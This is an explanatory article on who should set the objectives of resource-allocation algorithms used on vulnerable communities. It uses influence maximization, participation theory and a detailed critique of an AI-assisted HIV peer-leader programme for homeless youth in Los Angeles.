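# Whose objectives should an optimizing planner serve when it is used on vulnerable communities?

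## What an optimizing planner is told to maximize, and how that can be wrong

An optimizing planner is an algorithm that recommends how to allocate a limited resource, such as places on a training course, flats, cash transfers or hours of a health worker's time. Its recommendations aim to maximize or minimize a stated quantity, called the objective, which includes a decision about whose outcomes count and how much. Public agencies, charities and researchers have used such planners to choose which homeless young people to train as health educators, which villagers to teach first, which clusters of HIV infection to investigate and which people at risk of gun violence to approach. The people affected by these plans have rarely written the objective.

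Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026), in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, put the planner's task into a short formula. Each person has features x, which the planner can see, and an outcome y, which it usually has to predict. The planner looks for the rule π that solves

max E[u(y, π(x))] subject to E[π(x)] ≤ α

Here π(x) is the chance that a person with features x receives the resource, α is the share of the population that the programme can serve, and the utility function u gives the value of serving or not serving someone with outcome y. The choice of outcome and the utility function together make up the objective. For example, an employment office that wants to reach job seekers at risk of long-term unemployment might set u to 1 for each person served whose time out of work would exceed a cutoff, and to 0 otherwise. The best rule is then to serve people in order of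 their probability of exceeding the cutoff, highest first, until capacity runs out. This rule is optimal whether or not the service helps anyone find a job, because u does not include the service's effect on finding work.

Someone also decides the capacity α, though the planner takes it as given. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues point out that a programme that expands but keeps its old ranking rule may do far more good than one that perfects the rule but still serves too few people.

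### Influence maximization and a small example

Social-network interventions train or inform a few people, called seeds, who then influence others through their social ties. The standard way to choose seeds is influence maximization, which selects a fixed number of them to maximize the expected number of people eventually reached.

The problem comes from marketing. Domingos and Richardson asked which customers a firm should give free samples to so that word of mouth would spread a product as far as possible. Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos (2015) treated this as a discrete optimization problem and proved how well a simple method solves it in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network*, the journal version of work they first presented in 2003 and 2005.

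In one of their models, the independent cascade, information spreads in rounds from the seeds, who have it at the start. When people first receive the information, they get one chance to pass it to each friend who lacks it. Each attempt succeeds with a set probability, regardless of what has happened before. The process stops when a round reaches nobody new. The score of a seed set S, written σ(S), is the expected number of people who have the information at the end.

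Suppose a programme can train one person, and each attempt to share the training with a friend succeeds with probability 0.5. The community has seven members. One of them, the hub, has four friends who do not know each other. The other two are friends only with each other. If the programme trains the hub, the expected number of people reached, including the hub, is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. If it trains one of the pair, the expected number is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. A planner that maximizes expected reach therefore picks the hub, and the training reaches neither member of the pair.

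With more seeds and a larger network, the number of possible seed sets grows rapidly, and no known algorithm is sure to find the best one quickly. Planners usually use greedy selection instead. The planner picks the person who adds most to the expected reach, then the person who adds most given the first choice, and so on until it has picked all the seeds. To estimate how much each person adds, it simulates the cascade many times and averages the results.

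Greedy selection works well because influence has diminishing returns, a property called submodularity. A new seed adds at least as much to a small set of seeds as to a larger set that contains it. In the example, one of the hub's friends, chosen as the only seed, counts for 1, reaches the hub with probability 0.5, and through the hub reaches each of the other three friends with probability 0.25, for an expected total of 2.25. Once the hub is a seed, the same friend adds only 0.5, because the hub would have reached that friend half the time anyway. A member of the pair still adds 1.5, so the planner picks one of them as the second seed.

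Kempe and colleagues proved that greedy selection always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible expected reach, minus a small allowance for simulation error. This guarantee covers only expected reach, so a seed set can meet it, or even be optimal, and still leave the pair out.

Their article also attaches a weight to each person, which expresses how important it is to reach that person, and has the planner maximize the weighted total. A firm that sells textbooks, for example, might weight each college teacher by the number of students in the class. Plain influence maximization sets every weight to 1, so counting everyone equally is also a choice that somebody has to make. If each member of the pair had a weight above 2 and everyone else a weight of 1, the planner would train one of the pair first. The weights therefore matter more than the guarantee for the question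 of whose objective a planner serves. Two decades later, the unweighted form is still standard. *Fast and Scalable Influence Estimation in the Independent Cascade Model* (2026) sets out the same task of maximizing the expected spread through a network with a budget of k seeds.

### Four kinds of error in an objective

Objective misspecification is a gap between the objective as written and what it ought to capture. A plan can then score well and still be bad.

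Most programmes cannot measure what they care about, so they use a measurable proxy in its place. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, describe how American health systems choose patients for extra care using tools that predict each patient's future medical costs and treat high cost as a sign of high need. They attribute this choice to more than naivety, since hospitals collect data to bill insurers and so cost is what they have. Bondi, Xu and colleagues (2021) note in *Envisioning Communities*, citing an earlier audit, that one such algorithm led to a programme enrolling Black patients less often than white ones. Evaluators seldom have a perfect measure to check a proxy against. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) treats the ideal target of prediction as unobservable and warns that an evaluation's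 result can depend heavily on which reasonable proxy the evaluator uses instead. Reach is also a proxy in the seven-person example, because the training may reach three people and help none of them if the hub's friends already know what it would teach.

An objective can also leave out a harm. Judges in many American courts use risk scores to decide whether to release a defendant before trial, and the scores predict missed court dates and new crimes. Detention prevents both almost by definition. If a planner minimized only those two quantities and the jails had room, it would detain everyone, because its objective would not include the loss of liberty. Liu and colleagues cite researchers who instead modelled the harms that courts may do to defendants, such as lengthy sentences. Researchers can use the same kind of data to model either the risks defendants pose or the harms they may suffer,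 and they choose between these before they begin modelling.

Wrong weights are harder to spot, because equal weights look neutral. Bondi and colleagues compare maximizing a total to training a machine learning system on unbalanced data, which leads it to perform well on the majority class and poorly on the rest. A planner that maximizes total benefit will tend to favour groups that are large or easy to reach. Planners must also decide how to weigh need. Some programmes serve the worst-off first and others serve the people they would help most, who can be different people. An American scheme for the unemployed scored claimants by how long they were expected to stay on benefits and required those with high scores to attend job services. According to Liu and colleagues, an evaluation found that expected time on benefits was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. The scheme's administrators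 could defend the ranking as a way to serve the worst-off, or they could rank people by expected gain instead, but better predictions would not settle which they should do.

The last kind of error is leaving some affected people out of the objective altogether. Bondi and colleagues give the example of car makers, who long tested safety with dummies built like an average man; women were 47% more likely than men to be seriously injured in a crash. Leaving people out is mathematically the same as giving them a weight of zero. In practice it is worse than giving them a low weight, because nobody collects data on them, so nobody can rerun the plan with better weights to see what changes. Social-network interventions are prone to this error because they work by reaching people who never enrolled, and the objective may include only whether those people received a message, not what else happens to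 them.

All four errors differ from a wrong model of the world. Suppose that in the example the hub's friends hardly listen, so that each attempt there succeeds with probability 0.1, while the two members of the pair tell each other everything. Training the hub then reaches 1.4 people on average, and training one of the pair reaches 2. A planner that chose the hub would have the facts wrong, and better facts would correct its choice without changing the objective. *Thesis Proposal* (Wilder 2018), a plan for research on algorithms for health and social programmes, concentrates on factual errors of this sort. Agencies do not know how likely people are to share information, and they often do not know who is friends with whom. Online contacts can mislead, since a person may have hundreds of them and barely know most. One of Wilder's remedies treats the unknown probabilities as if an opponent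 set them, and looks for seeds that do nearly as well as possible whatever the opponent chooses. This protects the plan against ignorance about the network, but the objective is still total reach.

If a plan would still be bad when the planner had a perfect map of the ties between people and the exact probabilities, the fault lies in the objective. This test doesn't always separate a faulty objective from faulty information. A survey that misses isolated people makes the map wrong and also leaves those people out of the count being maximized. A proxy may also fail only because nobody has studied how it relates to the real outcome. In *AI for Social Impact*, Perrault, Fang and colleagues (2020) report an example from tuberculosis work in Mumbai. A model trained to produce successful interventions by health workers led to about 15% more successful interventions than a model trained to predict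 missed doses accurately, although it predicted missed doses less well. Accuracy had been a proxy for helping patients, and the researchers could measure the difference once they looked for it.

### Four answers to the question of whose objective

Someone has to say what the objective should capture before anyone can call it wrong. By default, the software's developers decide much of this, if only because they fill the gaps others leave. In *Which Humans?*, a paper for the Computing Research Association, Mihalcea, Andalibi and colleagues (2025) ask whom "human-centered AI" should centre on, and argue that a small group of developers should not settle which problems are worth solving. Four other candidates have a better claim to decide what the objective should capture.

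The agency that runs the programme, or the funder that pays for it, has a mandate, answers to a legislature or a board, and bears the blame for failure. Its staff also have to carry out the plan, and Liu and colleagues observe that front-line workers who disagree with a system's goals may ignore it. They cite a trial in which caseworkers largely disregarded an algorithm's advice about which employment programme would suit each client. The main difficulty is that a mandate is seldom precise enough to optimize. Research that Liu and colleagues cite on American housing vouchers found that the priority categories mixed old distinctions between the deserving and undeserving poor with a preference for people with local ties and a concern for health. A planner needs one formula, and whoever writes it promotes some of those aims over others. Liu and colleagues therefore regard formalizing a problem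 as a policy intervention in its own right, and want people to debate the goals before anyone looks at the data.

Another answer is to base the objective on what affected people say they want, because they know things about their own lives that nobody else does. Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the United States housing department on citizen participation, describes a case from Denver in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). Professional planners saw that local shopkeepers overcharged poor residents and concluded that the residents needed consumer education. The residents replied that the same shopkeepers gave credit and advice, and were often the only people in the neighbourhood who would cash a welfare or salary cheque. The planners had misunderstood the problem, so the objective changed, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead of the education programme.

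Yet stated wants depend on what people think they can get. Arnstein also describes surveys in which poor mothers ranked small playgrounds as their top wish. Most of them did not know what the options were, and they assumed that a modest request had the best chance. She suggests that playgrounds might have ranked lower if the mothers had known that free health insurance was possible. She had no survey that tested this guess, but the mechanism is plausible, and philosophers and economists have long discussed it. Bondi and colleagues, drawing on the economist Amartya Sen, make the general point that people might prefer other things in better circumstances.

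That weakness is the best reason for a third answer, which is to maximize people's welfare as experts judge it. A doctor or an economist may know of an option that the mothers had never heard of, and may have evidence about what works. Experts can also consider outcomes that nobody feels directly, such as a prevented infection. But experts can misjudge what people need, as the well-meaning planners in Denver did. They also disagree about what welfare consists of. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum has proposed a definite list of things that every person should be able to do and be, while others, including Bondi and colleagues, think that each community should draw up its own.

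The wider public also has a claim, because it pays for most of these programmes and bears some of the consequences when infection spreads or violence continues. An objective that counted only the people enrolled would ignore a neighbour who caught a disease from one of them. But when the wider public is counted, many small benefits can outweigh a grave harm to a few people. Contact-tracing apps during the COVID-19 pandemic, which Bondi and colleagues discuss, promised better public health in exchange for less privacy, and the loss of privacy fell more heavily on some groups than on others. The groups who stand to lose most often have the least say in how the public's interest is defined.

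### Degrees of voice

Affected people can have some say in choosing the objective without having full control over it. Arnstein's article is the standard account of how much say they can have. She wrote about three federal programmes of the 1960s, for urban renewal, reducing poverty and improving run-down neighbourhoods (Model Cities), when officials spoke constantly of "citizen participation" and meant very different things by it. She ranked these meanings on a ladder of eight rungs by how much power residents had over the result.

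| Rung | Name | What it gives residents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manipulation | Seats on advisory boards that exist to win their support |
| 2 | Therapy | Activities meant to "cure" them, while the programme stays as it is |
| 3 | Informing | News of their rights and options, often with no channel for a reply |
| 4 | Consultation | A chance to give opinions in surveys, meetings and hearings |
| 5 | Placation | A right to advise, while officials keep the right to decide |
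| 6 | Partnership | A share in decisions, under rules that neither side can change alone |
| 7 | Delegated power | A majority of seats, or a veto when negotiation fails |
| 8 | Citizen control | Full charge of policy and management |

Arnstein classes the lowest two rungs as nonparticipation and the next three as tokenism. In her account, residents have power only from partnership upward. In one of her examples of informing, black residents at a meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, objected that a plan put four playgrounds in the white district and two in the black one. An official answered with a technical account of land costs that most of them could not follow, and they endorsed the plan. In one of her examples of partnership, residents of Philadelphia threatened to protest against the city's funding application and won a rewritten agreement. It gave their organization five of eleven seats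 on the policy committee and more than $20,000 a month for staff and organizers. It also gave them a veto, since no plan could go to the city council until the organization had reviewed it and the two sides had settled their differences. The council still made the final decision under federal law. Of the first 75 Model Cities, about fifteen shared power to a significant degree, and in all but one of those the residents had forced the city to do so.

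For a planner, informing would mean publishing the objective, and consultation would mean asking people what weights they favour. Under partnership, the agency could not change the objective without the residents' agreement. Holding a veto is different from writing the objective, because people with a veto can stop a plan that harms them but cannot make the agency adopt a better one. Contestation involves more power than consultation but less than a veto. It lets people challenge the objective or its use, and someone with authority has to answer.

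Arnstein called her ladder provocative and acknowledged that it simplifies. Neither residents nor officials form a single bloc, and a ladder for a real city might need 150 rungs. She also set out the case against community control: it can fragment public services, cost more, conflict with professional standards, give power to local opportunists, and leave residents with responsibility but not enough money to succeed. The ladder measures power, not the quality of the decision. In Denver, residents on the fourth rung changed the goal of a programme because the planners listened, but residents' position on the ladder matters most where planners don't listen.

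### A proposal that communities define the good

Bondi and colleagues, three computer scientists and a philosopher at Harvard, argue that researchers in AI for social good seldom say what "good" means. Many default to adding up benefits, they say, which suits people trained to maximize functions. They also find a weaker standard inadequate, that a project should leave things better on balance than before, because it too ignores how benefits are distributed, takes no account of rights, and accepts preferences shaped by hardship. They propose that the communities a system will affect should decide whether it does good.

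The PACT framework rests on the capabilities approach, which Sen and Nussbaum developed as an alternative to measuring progress by income or satisfaction. The approach focuses on what people are able to do and be, such as whether they can move about safely, stay healthy or take part in politics. A project is good to the extent that it widens and equalizes those abilities, above all for people who have the fewest. Researchers would first identify every affected group and seek at least one member of each as a partner or adviser, with payment or other compensation for their time. The partners would choose which abilities to pursue, help design the system and judge its success. They could also end the project, which places the proposal well above the middle of Arnstein's ladder.

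Bondi and colleagues distrust a simple vote as a way to settle disagreement within a community, because a majority might favour a polluting factory by a river over the objections of those who would have to live beside it. They prefer moderated deliberation that seeks decisions all participants can reasonably accept, and they point to vTaiwan, which uses an online platform to find common ground on legislation. They also argue that a project should stop, preferably before it has begun, if the values of the researchers and the community are too far apart. Their example is a team that wants to prevent poaching where people find elephant hunting acceptable.

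The proposal is less purely democratic than its summary suggests. Bondi and colleagues set some constraints in advance: respect for liberty, fair distribution, and protection of each individual against sacrifice for the general welfare. If a community deliberated and still chose the factory, its choice would conflict with these constraints. PACT thus combines what people say they want with a theory of welfare taken from philosophers. This answers the worry about majorities but leaves open who decides when the two conflict. Bondi and colleagues acknowledge other difficulties, including the time and money required, the difficulty of assembling representative panels, and the lack of an agreed way to measure capabilities. They offer guiding questions but no results from a project that used this approach. Later critics of participation have questioned more forcefully whether it shifts any power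 at all.

### How a leading group chose its problems

Elizabeth Bondi, Lily Xu and Jackson Killian, the three computer scientists behind PACT, had all worked with Milind Tambe, whose research group has deployed more planners than most. In 2020, Perrault, Fang, Sinha and Tambe reviewed twelve years of that work, which included airport patrols, wildlife protection and public health. They choose projects that can lead to deployment soon, and they say that such work cannot be done without partners who know the problem. They begin each project with what they call immersion, in which they gather data, often travel to the site and talk to participants, and try to understand the problem from the perspective of "the decision-making agent". Their overall aim is to help one of the agents in a situation achieve a desirable social objective.

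In airport security, the choice of objective is uncontroversial. The agent was the police, and safety experts set the values in the objective based on how many lives an attack might take. In wildlife protection, the planner maximizes the number of snares that rangers can expect to find, and the people who set snares enter the model as adversaries. That objective leaves out Bondi's question about a community that accepts hunting. In public health, the plan is meant to benefit the same people it acts on, and the agency's perspective has to be used in place of theirs unless someone asks them.

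Perrault and colleagues insist on going into the field and consulting users, by which they mainly mean the people who will operate the system. They list fairness as "an emerging concern" and explain that it had previously been part of the partner organizations' ethos. In their HIV-prevention work with homeless young people in Los Angeles, those partners were social work researchers and the drop-in centres that the young people used.

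## Choosing peer leaders for HIV prevention among homeless youth in Los Angeles

Drop-in centres in Los Angeles give homeless young people food, clothing and help finding services. These young people face a high risk of HIV. Between 3% and 11.5% of homeless youth in the United States have the virus, according to Rice, Onasch-Vera and colleagues (2020) in *Preliminary Results from a Peer-Led, Social Network Intervention, Augmented by Artificial Intelligence*. Many homeless young people distrust adults, so health workers often train a few of them as peer leaders, who talk to their friends about condoms and HIV tests. According to Wilder, Onasch-Vera and colleagues (2018) in *End-to-End Influence Maximization in the Field*, a centre can usually train 15–20% of its young people, in groups of four to six, so someone has to choose which ones to train.

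### How reach became the objective

Eric Rice, a social work researcher at the University of Southern California, began looking at how peer leaders were chosen because peer-leader programmes had produced mixed results. They had reduced risky behaviour in several populations, but some prominent ones had failed. One explanation was that their messages taught facts about health but did little to change what people regarded as normal. Another was that the programmes chose the wrong leaders. They usually picked the most popular people, and some researchers argued that the choice of messenger could matter as much as the message.

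Rice took the problem of choosing leaders to Milind Tambe's group, then at the same university. Amulya Yadav, a doctoral student there, thanks Rice in his dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence for Low-Resource Communities* (Yadav, 2018), for giving him its central problem in his first year. Computer scientists already had a mathematical form of that problem, called influence maximization, in which the message is fixed and the only choice is who should carry it. If the team had pursued the other explanation, it would have needed to know which messages change behaviour, and an algorithm for choosing leaders would have been little help.

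The objective followed from this choice of problem. Rice, Wilder and colleagues (2021), in *A Peer-Led, Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Social Network Intervention to Prevent HIV Among Youth*, define it as the expected number of young people who receive information about HIV prevention. Each person in the network counts once, whatever their risk of infection, and the score does not depend on what they do with the information. Yadav acknowledges that the group's two earlier planners did not model behaviour change either.

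### What the pilots changed

The first of those planners, HEALER, scheduled several training sessions in sequence. It used a map of friendships that gave each uncertain friendship a probability of being real. After each session, staff updated the map with what the new peer leaders told them about their friends.

*Pilot Testing an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm That Selects Homeless Youth Peer Leaders* (Rice, Petering and colleagues, 2016) describes the first use of HEALER, with 62 people aged 16 to 24 at one Los Angeles centre. A Facebook application recorded which participants were friends with each other, and researchers added ties they observed over two weeks. HEALER selected 24 people as peer leaders in three rounds. Staff reached 16 of them, and 11 took part. A month later, 72.0% of the young people meant to receive messages said they had received one. The share who had taken an HIV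 test in the past six months was 57.9% at the start, 82.4% at one month and 76.3% at three months. Unprotected sex did not change. The pilot had no comparison group, and the surveys themselves may have prompted some people to take a test.

Later accounts of this pilot give different figures. *Influence Maximization for Social Good*, Yadav's (2019) dissertation proposal, reports that 36 of the 48 young people surveyed had received information and gives this as 66%, but 36 out of 48 is 75%. His dissertation, which leaves peer leaders out of the count, gives about 70%. The 72.0% in the original report is the safest figure to use, though all of these figures depend on what a few dozen people remembered.

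The group then ran two more pilots. One, with 56 people, used DOSIM, a planner built to handle uncertainty about how likely people are to share information. The other, with 55 people, trained the most popular young people. Yadav reports that information reached about 70% of non-leaders in the HEALER and DOSIM pilots and about 27% in the popularity pilot. He attributes much of the gap to friendships between leaders, which spread no new information because both friends have already been trained. These made up 21% of all friendships in the popularity pilot, compared with 8% in the HEALER pilot and 4% in the DOSIM pilot.

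The size of this advantage is uncertain. *Influence Maximization in the Field* (Yadav, Wilder and colleagues, 2017) reports 184% more spread than the popularity method, while the dissertation reports about 160%, which fits the figures of 70% and 27%. Each method was also tested on only one network, so differences between the groups of young people could explain part of the result. When Yadav simulated all three methods on the popularity pilot's network, the two planners still outperformed the popularity method, by about 53% and 76%. But those simulations use the planners' own assumptions about how information spreads. For DOSIM's own pilot, the simulation predicted a reach of about 40%, far below what the survey found. *Activating the "Breakfast Club"* (Hu, Wilder and colleagues, 2018) later showed that a different model of spread fitted the data on who had been influenced in these youth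 networks significantly better than existing models.

The pilots showed that Facebook was a poor guide to friendship, because homeless young people had limited access to it and their online contacts often did not match their real relationships. Nine of the 71 people whom researchers approached for the HEALER pilot declined to join, mainly because they did not want to share Facebook information, and five of those who joined had to create an account first.

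Attendance was a harder problem. Young people missed training because they had been arrested, had no money for the bus or did not trust the researchers. In a later field test of another planner, 14 of 18 invitations failed. Yadav considers it unethical to make up for absences by inviting twice as many people as the session can hold, because some might then be turned away. He also shows that inviting people only until enough have accepted can produce a poor group. For example, any two of the best four leaders may reach fewer people than the best pair would.

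HEALER and DOSIM were also impractical for an ordinary centre. Both needed a map of the whole network, which took a team of researchers days to collect, and DOSIM could run for hours on a high-performance computer. Wilder and colleagues designed CHANGE, the successor to both systems, to need far fewer interviews and run in minutes on a laptop.

### How CHANGE selects people

CHANGE starts with a list of the young people at a centre and a budget to interview about a fifth of them. Staff choose half of the interviewees at random and ask each one to list their friends at the centre. They then pick one friend at random from each list and interview that friend in the same way. Together, the lists form the planner's map of friendships.

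Interviewing a participant's friend tends to reveal more of the network than interviewing another random person, because people with many friends are named as friends more often. In the CHANGE pilot, participants averaged 2.98 ties, while a randomly chosen friend of a randomly chosen participant averaged 4.04. These well-connected friends may also make good leaders.

The lists leave out many ties. In a separate feasibility study with 72 young people, Wilder and colleagues collected 51 ties from the participants' own reports, 23 from researchers' observations and 46 from staff at the centre. Participants had named only 13% of the ties that staff reported and 8.7% of those that researchers observed. Some had presumably forgotten friends or preferred not to name them, and some of the ties reported by staff and researchers were probably wrong. In simulations, leaders chosen using the participants'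 reports still achieved at least 87% of the best reach the team could find, even if every additional tie was real. This supports using the lists to maximize the total number of people reached, but it is less reassuring for a person whose friends did not name them, since the planner may treat that person as unreachable.

The planner also has to cope with an unknown probability, p, that a person who has the information passes it to a given friend. Each programme takes months, so nobody can watch enough of them to estimate p. CHANGE tries ten possible values. Let g(pᵢ, pⱼ) be the expected number of people reached when the planner chooses leaders as if the probability were pᵢ, although it is really pⱼ. CHANGE plans with the value

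p* = argmax over pᵢ of [ min over pⱼ of g(pᵢ, pⱼ) / g(pⱼ, pⱼ) ]

The denominator is the reach the planner would achieve if it were given the true probability, so the ratio is the share of that reach it achieves without that information. For each candidate value, CHANGE finds the true probability at which this share is smallest. It then picks the candidate whose smallest share is largest. Without the denominator, the worst case would always be the lowest probability, because few messages spread at that probability whichever leaders are chosen, and the planner would optimize for that case alone.

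Wilder and colleagues give the ratios for a real network of about 150 homeless young people. The table shows four of them as percentages.

| Planner assumes | True p = 0.01 | True p = 0.2 | True p = 0.5 | True p = 0.8 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 81.0 | 83.4 | 88.1 | 81.0 |
| 0.2 | 88.7 | 100 | 97.0 | 96.8 | 88.7 |
| 0.5 | 85.5 | 95.7 | 100 | 98.8 | 85.5 |
| 0.8 | 84.9 | 93.1 | 97.8 | 100 | 84.9 |

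CHANGE therefore plans with 0.2 here. The percentages are all fairly high, so total reach does not depend much on this setting. Although the setting looks purely technical, it has more effect on who is chosen as a leader. With a low assumed probability, the planner picks leaders clustered in the well-connected core of the network, and as the assumed probability rises, it picks more young people at the edges.

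CHANGE selects people to invite in rounds. It assumes that each invited person has a 50% chance of attending, a figure based on the pilots. After each session, staff record who came, and the planner uses that record to choose the next group. In the seven-person example, if the planner invites the hub first and the hub attends, the best next choice is a member of the separate pair. If the hub doesn't attend, one of the hub's friends is a better choice.

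Wilder and colleagues proved that this procedure achieves at least (e − 1)/(2e − 1), or about 39%, of the reach of the best possible plan of this kind if the planner knows the network and p. In simulations on three real networks, CHANGE used interviews with 15–20% of the young people and achieved 70–88% of the reach that the same method achieved with a complete map. The researchers then tried CHANGE with 64 young people at a drop-in centre, where they interviewed 12 and trained 10 as peer leaders. Of the non-leaders who answered the follow-up survey, 80% had received information about HIV. Only 34 people answered that survey, and Wilder and colleagues do not claim that CHANGE reached more people than HEALER or DOSIM.

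### The trial

The main test ran from September 2016 to October 2018 and enrolled 713 people at three drop-in centres. In the first arm (253 participants), CHANGE chose the peer leaders. In the second (209), researchers chose the people with the most friends. In the third (251), researchers only observed, and participants had the centres' usual services, which included condoms and a weekly mobile HIV test. Each centre hosted each arm once, for nine deployments in total, with at least six months between deployments so that new clients could replace the old ones. In the two arms with peer leaders, about 20% of participants were to receive four hours of training and seven weekly check-ins.

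Peer leaders talk to everyone around them, so researchers could not give the programme to one young person and withhold it from that person's friends. They had to assign everyone at a centre at a given time to the same arm. Rice and colleagues call the design quasi-experimental and say it was not a randomized trial. Chance differences between populations therefore matter a good deal, and the arms did differ at the start. For example, 47% of participants in the CHANGE arm identified as lesbian, gay, bisexual or questioning, compared with 35% in the popularity arm. The analysis adjusted for such differences.

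The analysis also accounted for repeated answers from the same person, but neither the journal report nor the preprint describes an adjustment for the influence that people in the same network have on each other. The programme relies on that influence, which means that 253 people in three networks provide less evidence than 253 strangers would. The trial's confidence intervals are therefore probably too narrow.

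Researchers surveyed 472 people after one month and 415 after three, and about a quarter of the original group answered neither follow-up. People who missed both tended to know less about HIV and to use the centres less often, and were more likely to be in the popularity arm. The trial therefore collected the least data on the young people whom services were already least likely to reach.

The journal report gives these unadjusted percentages:

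| Outcome | Arm | Start | 1 month | 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anal sex without a condom | CHANGE | 27 | 18 | 18 |
| | Popularity | 33 | 35 | 24 |
| | Observation only | 22 | 21 | 24 |
| Vaginal sex without a condom | CHANGE | 36 | 30 | 20 |
| | Popularity | 42 | 43 | 32 |
| | Observation only | 46 | 35 | 40 |
| HIV test in past six months | CHANGE | 74 | 82 | 75 |
| | Popularity | 67 | 80 | 74 |
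| | Observation only | 72 | 81 | 83 |

For the two sexual behaviours, researchers asked about the most recent encounter with each of up to five partners in the past month. They compared how fast the odds of each behaviour changed in each arm. An odds ratio below 1 means the odds fell faster than in the observation-only arm. For anal sex without a condom, the preprint gives odds ratios of 0.69 for CHANGE (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.98) and 0.80 for the popularity method (0.55 to 1.17). CHANGE's result for vaginal sex was weaker, with an odds ratio of 0.78 (0.57 to 1.05). That interval includes 1, so the result is compatible with no effect.

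The benefit for anal sex extended beyond the peer leaders, who had weeks of contact with the research team. CHANGE's odds ratio was 0.67, with an interval of 0.46 to 0.95, in an analysis that allowed for leaders changing at a different rate from everyone else.

### Whether CHANGE beat the usual method

*Clinical Trial of an AI-Augmented Intervention for HIV Prevention in Youth* (Wilder, Onasch-Vera and colleagues, 2021) reports that the CHANGE group significantly reduced key risk behaviours and that the other groups did not. Rice and colleagues go further in the journal report, concluding that the algorithm "does a better job" of selecting leaders than popularity does. This conclusion does not follow from the significance results, because one method can reach statistical significance and another narrowly miss it even when the difference between them is small.

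The two odds ratios for anal sex are close. Their ratio, 0.69 divided by 0.80, is about 0.86, which favours CHANGE. The published figures are not enough to calculate an exact interval for this ratio, because both methods share a comparison group. If the estimates of change were about equally precise in all three arms, the interval would run from roughly 0.6 to 1.2. The trial is therefore compatible with either a substantial advantage for CHANGE or a modest advantage for popularity.

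The unadjusted percentages also show no lasting lead for CHANGE. Between the start and the third month, the share reporting anal sex without a condom fell by 9.7 percentage points in the CHANGE arm and by 9.6 points in the popularity arm. This comparison has its own weaknesses, because the popularity arm started from a higher level and lost more people.

The best evidence for CHANGE concerns speed. Rice and colleagues compared the two methods at one month and found a larger reduction with CHANGE (odds ratio 0.43, interval 0.19 to 0.97). They argue that speed matters because an early change in behaviour prevents infections sooner, and because many young people leave a centre within three months. They attribute the difference to popular people often sharing the same friends and so reaching the rest of the network later. Both arguments are reasonable, but the one-month comparison was a post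 hoc test, one of several between particular dates, and its interval only just excludes 1.

A change in the questionnaire weakens the comparison further. Researchers asked the first 54 people in the popularity arm, about a quarter of it, a different question about condoms: how often they had used one over the past month. They counted nearly everyone who did not almost always use one as having taken a risk, which could have raised the arm's measured risk at the start. The journal report is also inconsistent about the main result. Its abstract gives a p-value below 0.001 for CHANGE's effect on anal sex, but its text and table give 0.03, which matches the reported interval.

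The trial gives moderate evidence that a peer-leader programme using CHANGE reduced one risky behaviour compared with no programme, but only weak evidence that CHANGE chose better leaders than the usual method. A centre that already trains its most popular young people has some reason to try CHANGE, mainly for faster results, but it could not count on a larger effect.

### Testing and knowledge

The trainers asked peer leaders to promote condom use and regular HIV testing. The programme did not improve testing rates. They rose at first in all three arms, and by the third month the observation-only arm had the highest rate, 83%, against 75% with CHANGE and 74% with popularity. The preprint's odds ratio for CHANGE, where a figure above 1 would mean an improvement, was 0.81, with an interval of 0.58 to 1.12. Only the peer leaders became more likely than other participants to take a test. Rice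 and colleagues suggest in the preprint that a survey about testing may itself encourage people to get tested where tests are easy to find.

The study's abstract changed between the preprint and the journal article. The preprint abstract describes the messages as promoting HIV testing and condom use, and reports that testing rose in every arm with no difference between arms. The journal abstract describes the messages as promoting HIV knowledge and condom use, and omits the testing result, though the article includes it in the text and tables. A reader who saw only the journal abstract would not learn that the arms did not differ on testing, one of the two behaviours the leaders promoted.

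The knowledge results give less support to an objective based on information. Scores on an HIV quiz rose more in both active arms than in the observation-only arm, but neither arm showed a significant advantage once the analysis separated out the peer leaders. Rice and colleagues conclude that the gains came largely from the leaders. The quiz had only six questions, including some about local statistics that a friend might never mention, so it could have missed what people learned. Still, the trial provides little evidence that the wider network became better informed, which was what CHANGE was designed to achieve.

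### What the objective left out

Neither the journal report nor the preprint gives the number of participants who received a message from a peer leader. The trial measured outcomes other than reach, the quantity CHANGE maximized, so its results cannot show how good a proxy reach is for safer behaviour.

A comparison with the HEALER pilot suggests that the planner's objective is only loosely related to changes in behaviour. In the pilot, where most participants received a message, HIV testing rose and unprotected sex did not change. In the trial, sex without a condom fell in the CHANGE arm, but testing did no better than in the observation arm. The pilot had no comparison group, and its leaders had concentrated on testing, which may explain part of the contrast. But if results can differ this much under the same objective, much of what a programme achieves probably depends on the message and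 the services around it, which do not affect the planner's score.

Maximizing reach could also select the wrong leaders if people change their habits only after hearing the same advice from several friends. A planner that maximizes reach avoids overlap, because a second message to the same person adds nothing to its score. The popular leaders share friends, which limits how many people they can inform, but that overlap would be an advantage if people need repeated advice. The early fall in risky sex under CHANGE is some evidence against this worry, but it is too uncertain to settle the question.

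Giving every young person equal weight was another choice. Some face a much higher risk of HIV than others, and an objective meant to prevent infections would give them more weight. But the planner would then need data on each person's sex life or drug use before it could choose leaders. CHANGE counts everyone equally, so it needs only a map of friendships, which protects privacy but makes targeting less precise. Equal weights can also lead to unequal reach across groups, which the next section examines.

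The planner's objective did not account for the burden or risk to peer leaders. Its formula counted each leader as one place in the budget, whether the role was easy or dangerous for that person. Leaders gave up half a day for training and had to bring up sex and HIV with people they might depend on for safety or a place to sleep. Researchers paid them $60 for the training and $20 for each check-in, up to a total of $200. Leaders most commonly attended four check-ins, which would bring the total to $140. They received no separate payment for the conversations with friends on which the programme depended.

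### Who had a say

Rice and colleagues write that the programme's design drew on earlier studies, community collaborations, "youth input" and the team's long experience with homeless young people. The project had a community advisory board, but the journal report does not list its members or powers, or describe any young person helping to decide what the planner should maximize. The preprint cites earlier work by Rice's group on whether homeless youth would accept a peer programme delivered face to face and online. Such work counts as consultation on Arnstein's ladder, because young people can influence how a programme operates but the researchers still choose the objective.

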